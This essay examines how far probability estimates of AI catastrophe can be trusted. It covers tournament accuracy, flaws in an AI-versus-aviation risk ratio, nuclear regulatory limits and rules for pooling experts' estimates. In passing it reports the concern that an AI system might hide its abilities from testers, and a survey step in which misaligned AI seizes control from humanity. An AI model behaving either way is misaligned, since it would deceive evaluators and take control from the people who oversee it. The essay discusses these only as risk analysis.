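The largest test of whether exact probabilities contain real information used forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. When they rounded to three levels, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

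Rounding the forecasts made the average score 31% worse with two levels, 12% worse with three and 2% worse with seven, so the precise numbers carried useful information. For superforecasters, the losses were 562%, 236% and 40%. These percentages are so large partly because superforecasters' errors were small to begin with.

The results are less clear for low probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast below about 14% to about 7%, the average Brier score became 3% worse, but the score on the median question improved slightly. Under the logarithmic score, rounding improved both the average and the score on the median question. Many forecasters evidently gave probabilities that were too close to zero. But rounding superforecasters' low probabilities made their average Brier score 86% worse, so those probabilities did contain information.

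The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, each about nine percentage points wide if they are equal. The 2022 tournament's medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, both fall within the lowest level. The political forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, while the year 2100 is about 350 times as far away.

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across that question and three others on tests of AI ability,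 superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Faster progress in language models would make all four results more likely, so it is fairer to say that superforecasters were badly wrong once, about the speed of progress, rather than four times. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation wrongly assumes the results are independent.

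Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more than they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple forecast that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend.

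In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had published his own forecasts, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

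Forecasters' largest error was about when AI would solve famous open problems. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that as late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one within the year. He calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

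Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was at 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

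### From forecasting progress to forecasting harm

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be credible, because forecasters can make many of them and soon check the results. But they warn that the milestones may mean little. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

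Hickman suggests using such forecasts to decide whom to believe, since someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI's progress may not understand where it is going. This seems reasonable for claims about progress, but supporting a claim about catastrophe also requires understanding how advanced AI could cause harm and how governments and companies would react.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This is weak evidence, because there were only 38 questions and many had nothing to do with AI. But it means neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to a better forecasting record.

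In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who uses the estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because research had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The questions that have since resolved weaken that advice, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the specialists were closer on the AI questions.

A forecaster who underestimated AI progress has some reason to raise an estimate of catastrophe, but perhaps not by much. The 2026 panel's median probabilities of catastrophe for 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts those figures and raises the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise the total probability of catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%. The surprises of the past two years support a higher probability of rapid progress, but they don't show whether the 10%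 estimate of catastrophe under rapid progress is right.

Forecasts of AI's effects have a different record from forecasts of its abilities. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. AI's mathematical ability improved much faster than people expected, but this didn't cause the upheaval that some associated with it. Harm may also lag behind ability, though a cyberattack doesn't depend on companies reorganising their work.

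### Reasons the estimates may be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect exaggerated estimates of the risk. Many people become AI researchers because they believe the technology will change the world, and then spend their careers among others who believe it. In AI safety circles, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting also attracts people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long worried about AI.

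These are plausible reasons for bias, but none of them shows how large it is. The record on AI progress is a reason to suspect the opposite error. If forecasters gave low estimates of the risk partly because they expected slow progress, as many superforecasters may have, those estimates were probably too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of a range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. In a note, they specify that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, when the median might better reflect what the forecaster believes.

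The mean is the right way to combine estimates that seem equally likely to be correct. If three sealed boxes of raffle tickets have winning shares of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, someone who picks a box at random and draws one ticket has a 3.4% chance of winning. That is the mean of the three shares; the median is only 0.1%. A forecaster who thinks these three figures are equally likely to be the true risk of catastrophe should therefore say 3.4%, which does not exaggerate the risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue more generally that a single number can always replace a range of probabilities.

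Some readers thought the argument from unreliability also undermined Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. In the discussion of the essay on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander wrote that if nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

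Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a partial answer, which is that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their numbers, while people who want to leave things alone need not. Many people would accept this as a principle about who has to persuade whom in a democracy, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is small. Englander is right that someone who rejects a 10% estimate as groundless has no better grounds for an estimate of 0.01%.

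Another reader made a similar point with an example tentatively credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose people learned from a reliable source that aliens would arrive in 20 years, but nothing about what they wanted. People would have no reference class or theory for estimating the danger, yet hardly anyone would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. The example assumes that the aliens are definitely coming, whereas people still dispute whether superintelligent AI is. But it does show that people can be in danger even when they have no good estimate of the risk.

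### What a government could use the numbers for

Even unreliable probabilities could help a government if they changed sensibly as evidence arrived. Hickman's example is the war in Ukraine. In the weeks before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Foreign Policy wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. A reader would have learned something useful from the rise alone, even if 34% was a poor initial estimate.

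But troop movements gave those forecasters new evidence every week. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is so little evidence about AI catastrophe either way that forecasts mostly reflect what people believed when they started thinking about the subject.

Hickman also argues that numbers make disagreements easier to examine, and imagines two people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If such an attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they had largely expected the attack.

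The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, gives a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe from the attack alone, which is ten times the person's original estimate of the whole risk. The mistake is probably a slip, but it supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be "worrying".

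Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials will put such numbers into a cost-benefit calculation and take drastic steps because of them. They want governments to ignore surveys that only average researchers' answers, and they want forecasters to explain how they reached their estimates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between theirs and Hickman's. Lohn accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts can describe uncertainty in other ways and needn't ask only for probabilities.

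### Analytic confidence

In the spring of 2011, US intelligence analysts gave President Obama estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Intelligence agencies often report their confidence in a judgement, either with its probability or instead of it. In 2017 US agencies gave their confidence, but no probability, for two judgements about Vladimir Putin. They had "high confidence" that he had interfered in the US presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had the same confidence that he had done so to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence".

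In *Analytic Confidence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue that the word "confidence" mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their survey experiments, each separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. People with little forecasting experience could also tell the three apart.

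A town council might hear that a flood and a landslide each have a 10% chance of striking next year. The flood estimate comes from 90 years of river records, and the landslide estimate comes from a geologist who has looked at the slope from the road. Other geologists' estimates for the landslide range from 1% to 40%, but a week of drilling would show whether the slope is stable. The council should pay for the drilling before it moves anyone out of the houses below. More study would hardly change the flood estimate, so the council can decide now whether to build a flood wall.

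Narayanan and Kapoor use this framework themselves and say that forecasts of AI extinction do badly on the reliability of the evidence and on the range of reasonable opinion. The evidence since 2024 gives little reason to disagree with them on either point.

It is harder to judge how far new information could change the estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, resolving even one of the best cruxes would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap on average. But some answers could matter much more than that. If a safety test could lower an expert's estimate from 10% to 1%, a government has good reason to pay for the test before doing anything drastic. If no evidence likely to arrive in the next few years could change the estimate much, the government gains little by waiting for a better one.

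## What the comparison with aviation carries over

Dividing a weakly supported estimate by a well-measured one can make it look much firmer. In January 2026 Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, wrote that experts judge AI to be at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. The claim accompanied a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel put the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, and cited forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%.

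### Rebuilding the 4,000

Noetel's article gives these inputs but not the calculation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) attributes the figures to a technical report compiled two months earlier. The obvious calculation takes the lowest estimate, 2% by 2100, which is about 1 in 3,700 a year if the risk is constant, and divides it by 1 in 30 million. The result is about 8,000, twice the published ratio. A ratio of 4,000 would require a risk of 1% by 2100, which is below the range Noetel cites. The difference must come from either a further adjustment or an error.

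The mismatched units are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The AI figure of 1 in 3,700 is a risk per year, while the aviation figure of 1 in 30 million is a risk per flight. For someone who takes 20 flights a year, the ratio of yearly risks is 400, not 8,000. The AI figure is also the chance that a catastrophe happens, while the aviation figure is the chance that a particular passenger dies. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, an average person's chance of dying in it would be 1 in 37,000 a year, and the ratio would fall from 400 to 40.

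Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day seems to come from multiplying aviation's death toll, which the article puts at about 150 a year, by the ratio of 4,000. That gives 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly 1,600 a day, enough to fill five of the planes. A 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 averages out at about 600 deaths a day, which would fill fewer than two. Neither average reflects what the forecasters believe. Five crashes a day would be obvious on the first day, but somebody who gives the catastrophe a 2% chance thinks it 98% likely that nothing of the kind will happen this century.

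The risk of flying is the better-known half of the ratio, but estimates of it also vary. Using IATA's five-year fatality risk for all airlines, 0.12 per million flights (1 in 8.3 million), lowers the ratio from 8,000 to about 2,200. Noetel's figure is close to IATA's rate for its member airlines alone, 0.03 per million. It also fits 150 deaths among 4.5 billion passengers, roughly the number airlines carry in a year.

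Deaths vary a lot from year to year, though. According to AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025), the United Nations' aviation agency counted 72 deaths on scheduled flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. With 4.5 billion passengers in each year, the ratio would be about 17,000 for 2023 and about 4,100 for 2024. The 2024 result is very close to the published figure, perhaps by coincidence.

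Changing the estimate for AI changes the ratio much more. The table converts each of several people's estimates into a constant yearly risk and divides it by the risk of one flight. The estimates refer to different kinds of catastrophe, as estimates in public argument usually do.

| Estimated risk from AI | Ratio if a flight's risk is 1 in 30 million | Ratio if it is 1 in 8.3 million |
|---|---|---|
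| Below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, assuming he means by 2100) | Below 40 | Below 11 |
| 0.12% by 2100 (median sceptic, 2023 project) | 480 | 130 |
| 2% by 2100 (median expert in 2026, slow progress) | 8,000 | 2,200 |
| 10% by 2100 (median expert in 2026, rapid progress) | 42,000 | 12,000 |
| 20% by 2100 (median worried participant, 2023 project) | 89,000 | 25,000 |
| 10% within ten years (Evan Hubinger's minimum) | 320,000 | 88,000 |

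The comparison therefore creates false precision. Using the other of these two aviation figures changes the ratio by a factor of about four, while using a different informed person's estimate of AI risk can change it by a factor of thousands. The sceptics' estimates put the ratio far below "at least 4,000", although that phrase sounds like the cautious lower limit of a measurement. The ordering is more robust, since every row shows a higher risk for a year of AI development than for a single flight, but it still depends on the units. At IATA's average rate, someone who takes 20 flights a year runs a greater risk from flying than LeCun's figure implies from AI.

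At least one article also misinterpreted the number. Academic Jobs' *UQ Reveals Australia's AI Safety Gap is 4000 Times Bigger Than Thought* explained the gap with "per-use failure rates", which it put at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for AI in critical systems and 1 in 100 million for aviation. Noetel's ratio is based on a forecast about the rest of the century, not on how often an AI system fails when somebody uses it. The article shows that such a forecast can easily be mistaken for a test result, though one article on a recruitment website doesn't show how readers in general understood the claim.

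### A plane that has never flown

Some of these faults are specific to Noetel's version of the plane comparison. Harari and colleagues never divided an opinion about AI by an accident rate. They describe passengers considering a single plane. Half of its engineers see a 10% chance of disaster, and no crash record is given. The plane is more like a prototype before its first flight than a scheduled service. Such a prototype has no accident record, so the objection that AI lacks one doesn't apply to their comparison.

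Even a very uncertain estimate can be good enough to act on, as long as every plausible value leads to the same choice. If the engineers' 10% estimate for the prototype were a hundred times too high, the true risk would be 0.1%, still about 8,000 times the risk of an average flight. Most people would turn down a seat at either level of risk.

This defence still doesn't persuade sceptics such as Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI has no way to cause a catastrophe and so disputes more than the size of the 10% estimate. The engineers in the story also get their authority from aviation's long experience, and AI researchers have no comparable experience with catastrophes. The story can persuade only people who already give the worried engineers some weight.

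### Learning from crashes

If a prototype passes its tests, it enters ordinary service, and engineers can start to correct their judgments using its accident record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives four reasons why this way of learning may fail for AI. Some harms could be global or irreversible, abilities may improve faster than safeguards, competition may reward speed over safety, and an AI system might hide its abilities from testers.

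Only the very largest disasters would leave no chance to learn from them, because they would be irreversible. Developers and governments would probably learn a good deal from a smaller disaster of the kind that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought more likely than not by 2050. It is less clear that they would learn how to control a far more capable system, which might fail for different reasons.

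### How much risk people accept

Aviation's record shows how little danger people accept from a technology they find useful, though not how dangerous AI is. People don't seem to have one fixed limit, however. In Noetel's survey, nearly everyone wanted AI to be as safe as flying, but only half refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. That risk is 300,000 times Noetel's figure for a flight. But 80% of respondents also supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

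*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives two levels for the risk that radiation from an accident kills a particular person. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million a year, inspectors don't press for improvements, provided the estimate is credible. For accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. None of these numbers has legal force. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the levels to decide where to concentrate.

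If AI has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, each person's risk is 1 in 37,000 a year, which lies between ONR's two levels for an individual. But the chance of the event is 1 in 3,700 a year, or 27 times the upper level for accidents that kill at least 100. If the chance by 2100 is 10%, the risk is about 1 in 7,100 a year for each person and 1 in 710 for the event, and both exceed ONR's upper levels. A limit designed for 800 million deaths would presumably be much stricter, since ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) applied the rule that potentially worse accidents should be rarer.

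### Limits on abilities instead of risks

AI developers have mostly written their own rules, which tend to limit abilities rather than probabilities. A capability threshold describes an ability an AI system might gain, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If tests show that a system has reached the threshold, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards.

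Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores reflect what companies had written down by 2025, which may differ from what they do.

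*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares the main government approaches to AI in the European Union, China and the United States and finds that none states an acceptable risk as a number. By contrast, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*.

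Capability thresholds have one large advantage over limits on risk, because evaluators can test whether a system has reached a threshold but can't measure the probability of catastrophe. Without a limit on risk, though, outsiders can't tell whether safeguards are strong enough, even if they know that the safeguards stop 99% of attempts. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek a system's help with a weapon that could kill hundreds, and the safeguards stop all but ten. If each of those ten has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance of an attack is about 1% a year, which is a thousand times ONR's upper level for accidents with at least 100 deaths.

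Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. They demonstrate this on an automatic braking system for cars. The method suits brakes because testers can vary the input thousands of times and count the failures. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and nobody could draw up a representative sample of situations in which an AI system might take over a country. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists how to decide what risk is acceptable among the field's unsettled questions.

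### Applying a nuclear limit to a belief

Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, compared AI with other industries when the Delphi study came out. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), he called it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability of catastrophe in so many areas. He said that in mature fields such as nuclear power or aviation, people would find risks at that level intolerable.

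Thompson is right about the size. A 10% chance over five years is about 1 in 47 a year, more than 2,000 times ONR's upper level for accidents that kill at least 100 people. The two figures don't cover quite the same events, because Saeri and colleagues also counted financial losses of $100 billion with no deaths. But even if only one in a hundred of the catastrophes the experts had in mind killed at least 100 people, the risk would still be about 20 times ONR's upper level.

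It is harder to say whether a limit for calculated risks can apply to an average of opinions. ONR's levels come from actual industrial data, so ONR wants operators to compare them with realistic estimates rather than worst cases. Operators of complex plants calculate those estimates from the ways the plant could fail. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compared a reactor design with the regulator's targets in this way before construction. If a calculated risk is too high, engineers can see which failures contribute most, change the design and calculate again. They can't do this with a survey average because it isn't calculated from specific failures.

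Yet *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the British framework's categories, from unacceptable to broadly acceptable, as covering risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". ONR's draft also allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain, and operators are expected to demonstrate safety more rigorously in such cases.

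The Delphi survey can't establish that AI breaches a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, because nobody knows whether the experts' 10% is wrong by a factor of a thousand. But a regulator could apply the limit without the survey. ONR explains that under the British system the operator must build a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough. An operator could not meet this duty just by saying that critics' estimates were unreliable. If AI developers had the same duty, unreliable estimates would be a reason to ask them for better evidence.

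Sceptics can fairly object that this settles the dispute by assigning the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on those who want restrictions. Parliament put it on nuclear operators, but nobody doubted that a reactor could release radiation, whereas people still dispute whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A government that demanded proof of safety against every imaginable danger would have to demand it for every new technology. The builders' duty to show safety carries over from aviation and nuclear power to AI only if the hazard is credible. Showing that it is credible also takes evidence, though much less than measuring its probability.

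Aviation's exact limits need not carry over to AI. In ONR's guide for the general public on the nuclear framework, British regulators accept that some industries' risks are more tolerable than others', but they insist that every industry be clear about its risks and the limits within which it should operate.

### A fairer wording

A more honest version of the comparison would leave out the ratio and keep the two kinds of number apart. It might read:

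Judging from accident records, the chance of dying on an average flight is about 1 in 8 million, probably to within a factor of two. AI has no such record. In 2026, the median expert on one panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Other informed people put the risk of catastrophe close to zero or well above half, and nobody can yet test who is right. If the panel's figures are even roughly correct, the risk is far higher than the one British regulators accept for a nuclear accident that kills a hundred people. None of the main AI laws yet sets a numerical risk limit that developers must show they meet.

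## Combining experts who disagree

Experts give different probabilities of AI catastrophe, but most cost-benefit calculations need a single number. Pooling combines their probabilities into one by a stated rule. The choice of rule hardly matters when the experts roughly agree, but it can change the result tenfold when they disagree as much as they do about AI.

Suppose five experts answer the same question, with the same threshold and date, and give 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 99%. Real people have published estimates close to each of these figures.

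### Four rules

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. Here it is 1.2501 / 5, or about 25%. The median is the middle answer, 5%.

The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities together and takes the nth root, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), which gives about 2.5%. However, this rule is inconsistent. If the minister applies it to the experts' probabilities of no catastrophe, it gives about 38%, so the two results add up to about 40% instead of 100%.

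Dividing each answer by their total solves the problem and raises the probability of catastrophe to 6.2%. The geometric mean of the odds gives the same result more directly. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 20% probability is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. For n experts, the rule multiplies their odds, takes the nth root to get pooled odds O, and converts these back into a probability with O / (1 + O). In this example, the 1% and 99% experts cancel out because their odds, 1 to 99 and 99 to 1, multiply to 1. The pooled odds are about 1 to 15.

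The table shows how each rule responds when one expert leaves or changes an answer.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the 99% expert | Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | Highest answer becomes 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 6.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 2.5% | 1% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 14% |

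Nearly four-fifths of the arithmetic mean comes from the expert at 99%, so the result depends heavily on whether the panel includes that person. The arithmetic mean barely changes if the most sceptical expert's estimate drops from one in ten thousand to one in a billion. Under the odds rule, the same change cuts the pooled probability to about a ninth of what it was.

The odds rule is just as sensitive to very high estimates. Raising one estimate from 99% to 99.99%, both of which sources attribute to Roman Yampolskiy, would move the pooled result from 6.2% to 14%. Nobody has evidence about AI precise enough to distinguish those two figures. An estimate of exactly 0%, such as Marc Andreessen's, makes both geometric means zero unless another expert says 100%, in which case the odds rule gives no answer.

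### The case for each rule

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts has the correct view of AI and nobody can tell which, as it was for the three boxes of raffle tickets.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a further reason. In its example, exactly one of three candidates must get a job, and three experts each give a different candidate 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each candidate's pooled probability should be one third, and the arithmetic mean gives that. The odds rule gives each candidate 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. A reader suggested scaling the results up so that they total 100%. The author replied that the first candidate's probability would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

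Another argument in the essay is that an unreliable expert can distort an arithmetic mean only by a limited amount, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. That is true of a large panel, but on a panel of five, one expert can still move the mean by almost 20 percentage points.

Another reader objected with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain. But the same ten estimates could come from people asked whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine could estimate 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth says 1 in 10 after looking it up and finding it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. No rule that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both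 cases.

The best argument for geometric pooling concerns people who have gathered separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same opinion about a coin and then toss it 100 times each. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so they should think the coin is close to fair. If they average their opinions about the coin's bias arithmetically, they conclude that it is probably biased one way or the other. Geometric pooling centres their shared opinion on a fair coin, though it leaves them only as confident as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses.

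This helps less with AI than it may seem, because the experts started with different opinions and share much of their evidence. The minister also wants the probability of one event, which corresponds to the chance of heads on the next toss. Averaging the two people's forecasts for that toss also gives 50%.

The odds rule has a slightly better forecasting record than the median or the arithmetic mean. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, with more weight on recent forecasts, its average Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). This may be because the odds rule tends to give more extreme answers, which helps if the forecasters are too cautious, as Metaculus users were for some years. Most of the questions were about ordinary events, so the results provide little evidence about how to combine estimates as far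 apart as one in a billion and 99%.

The choice also depends on how people measure a forecast's error. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and someone wants a combined forecast that is sure to score better than picking one of the two at random would on average. The forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is the arithmetic mean, 30%, under the Brier score and the odds-based pool, 25%, under the logarithmic score.

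The median is useful because one extreme answer can't move it far, but it doesn't reflect how worried a minority is. If three experts put the risk at zero and two put it at 90%, the median would be zero.

The arithmetic mean seems the best of the four methods for a decision about AI when the experts disagree about how the technology will behave. The minister should then find out how much of the result comes from one expert, and whether that expert deserves a fifth of the weight.

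### Bates's argument against averages

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay contest entry, the health economist Bates argued that averages mislead when uncertainty about AI spans several factors of ten. The essay adapts a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to explain why people see no aliens. The average estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy can be high even if it is quite likely that ours is the only one.

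Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts at least to some degree. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The steps included aligned AI being much harder to build than misaligned AI, and a misaligned system gaining enough power to take control from humanity. The average estimates for each step ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave a risk of 18.7%.

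Next, Bates made 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by drawing an answer for every step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six answers. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. They were often low because one small number makes the product small, and no later step can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

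The arithmetic behind that conclusion is sound, but the forecasts imply a probability of catastrophe higher than 1.6%. In 7.6% of them, the risk was above 35%. If each forecast is equally likely to be right, those cases alone contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%. Taking the arithmetic mean of the answers at each step and multiplying the six means gives the same figure without a simulation. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each step as odds.

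A second objection is that the method mixes different people's answers. One reader imagined an optimist who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and a pessimist who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Drawing each step at random from either person lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most of the artificial forecasts include several of the optimist's answers, a mixture neither person believes. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%, nearly twice the result from mixing. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method.

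The chain of steps also affects the result, because it describes one route to catastrophe and counts everything else as safe. Somebody could equally list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, ask for probabilities, and find by the same method that most worlds are very dangerous.

Bates argues more convincingly that an average is a poor guide to deciding what to do. In the discussion of the essay, Bates compared the problem to buying a house in an area where the fire risk is said to be 10% a year. A builder then reveals that the risk is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and about 1% for the others. The buyer should find out who wired the house. A plan made for a 10% risk would suit neither case, because at 1% the house needs little extra protection and at 50% the buyer should rewire it or sell it.

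### Weighting experts by their record

All four rules weight every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known alternative, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. Risk analysts have used it to assess risks from volcanoes and nuclear accidents.

In Cooke's method, experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The method scores them on calibration and on how informative their answers are. An expert whose ranges contain the true value for only four out of ten questions is badly calibrated, since someone with well-calibrated 90% ranges would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of doing that badly. Another expert might give ranges that always contain the true value but are too wide to be useful, and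 would score poorly for information.

The pooled probability is then a weighted mean, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, in which the weights add up to 1. If the expert at 99% did badly on the test and received a weight of 5%, and the other four shared the rest equally, the five experts' mean would fall from 25% to 11%.

Analysts can test volcano experts with questions about past eruptions and similar volcanoes. AI catastrophe has no past cases, so analysts have to choose questions about something else, and that choice can determine who gets the most weight. In the 2022 tournament, the questions about AI alone would have favoured the AI experts, while the full set would have favoured neither group. A test could still reduce the weight given to people who are badly overconfident on every topic.

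### When an equal disagrees

The minister has to combine other people's opinions, while each expert has to decide whether to change their own. Philosophers have studied the experts' problem mostly through disagreements between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each friend should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. This response is called conciliation, and its strict form is the equal weight view.

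Adam Elga defends the equal weight view with the example of a horse race. Two people who consider each other equally good judges disagree about which horse won. Suppose it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred such races, that person could be almost certain of being the better judge without having checked a single result, which Elga finds absurd.

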